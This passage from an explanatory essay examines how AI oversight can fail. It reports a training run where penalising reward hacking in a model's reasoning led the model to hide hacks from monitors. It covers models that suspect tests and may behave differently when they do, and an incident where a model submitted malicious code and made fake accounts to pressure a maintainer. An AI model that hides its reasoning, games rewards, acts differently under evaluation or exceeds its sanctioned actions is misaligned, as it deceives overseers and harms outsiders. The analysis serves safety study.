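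The professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which is the same kind of rule as the prosecutor's. Over 200,000 interactions, the program mostly settled on recommending every strong student and 45% of the weak ones, or on a mirror image in which a recommendation counted against the student. The recruiter earned 0.06 per student on average, compared with 0.33 under honest reporting. The program learned to mislead from the rewards alone, without being told to. The frankness of language models that only read about a bias in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how models trained directly on that bias would report.

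Developers of language models face a messier version of this problem, because training can change the evidence they use to monitor a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

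According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while an overseer who counted only hacking-related words would have thought that hacking was declining.

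In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The result does not show that the model meant to hide anything, because training may simply have favoured reasoning without the telltale words, but the effect on the overseer is the same. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The clear differences in reasoning between the Werewolf players help an overseer only as long as training has not taught models to leave such signs out.

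### Models that suspect a test

A hidden motive is also harder to find if the model behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

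A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for a change in behaviour in its own audits, using an AI judge that scored each transcript with access to readings of the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

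A model might always behave well when it suspects a test and misbehave in one case in twenty when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 test cases, only 40 cases can expose it, and testers would see about two failures. If it suspects a test in 10% of 1,000 real cases, it would misbehave about 45 times. A model that misbehaves in 0.2% of all cases, whether or not it suspects a test, would produce the same test results. To tell these two models apart, testers need to know how suspicion affects the model's choices and how often it suspects a test in real use.

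A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, to find protected data in a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was in the overseer's position, and the fake accounts, like advisers who share an employer, added no independent evidence.

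Mythos 5 attacked outsiders without being instructed to. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

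This comparison of words and actions resembles the second game in the experiment by Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues, which showed that some benevolent explanations were excuses. The comparison here suggests that the model's belief in a simulation was also at least partly an excuse. But the direct question may have made the model think about something it had overlooked during the task, in which case both its answer and its earlier reasoning could have been sincere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

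Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated caused the change. Good test results alone cannot settle the disagreement, because either cause would produce them.
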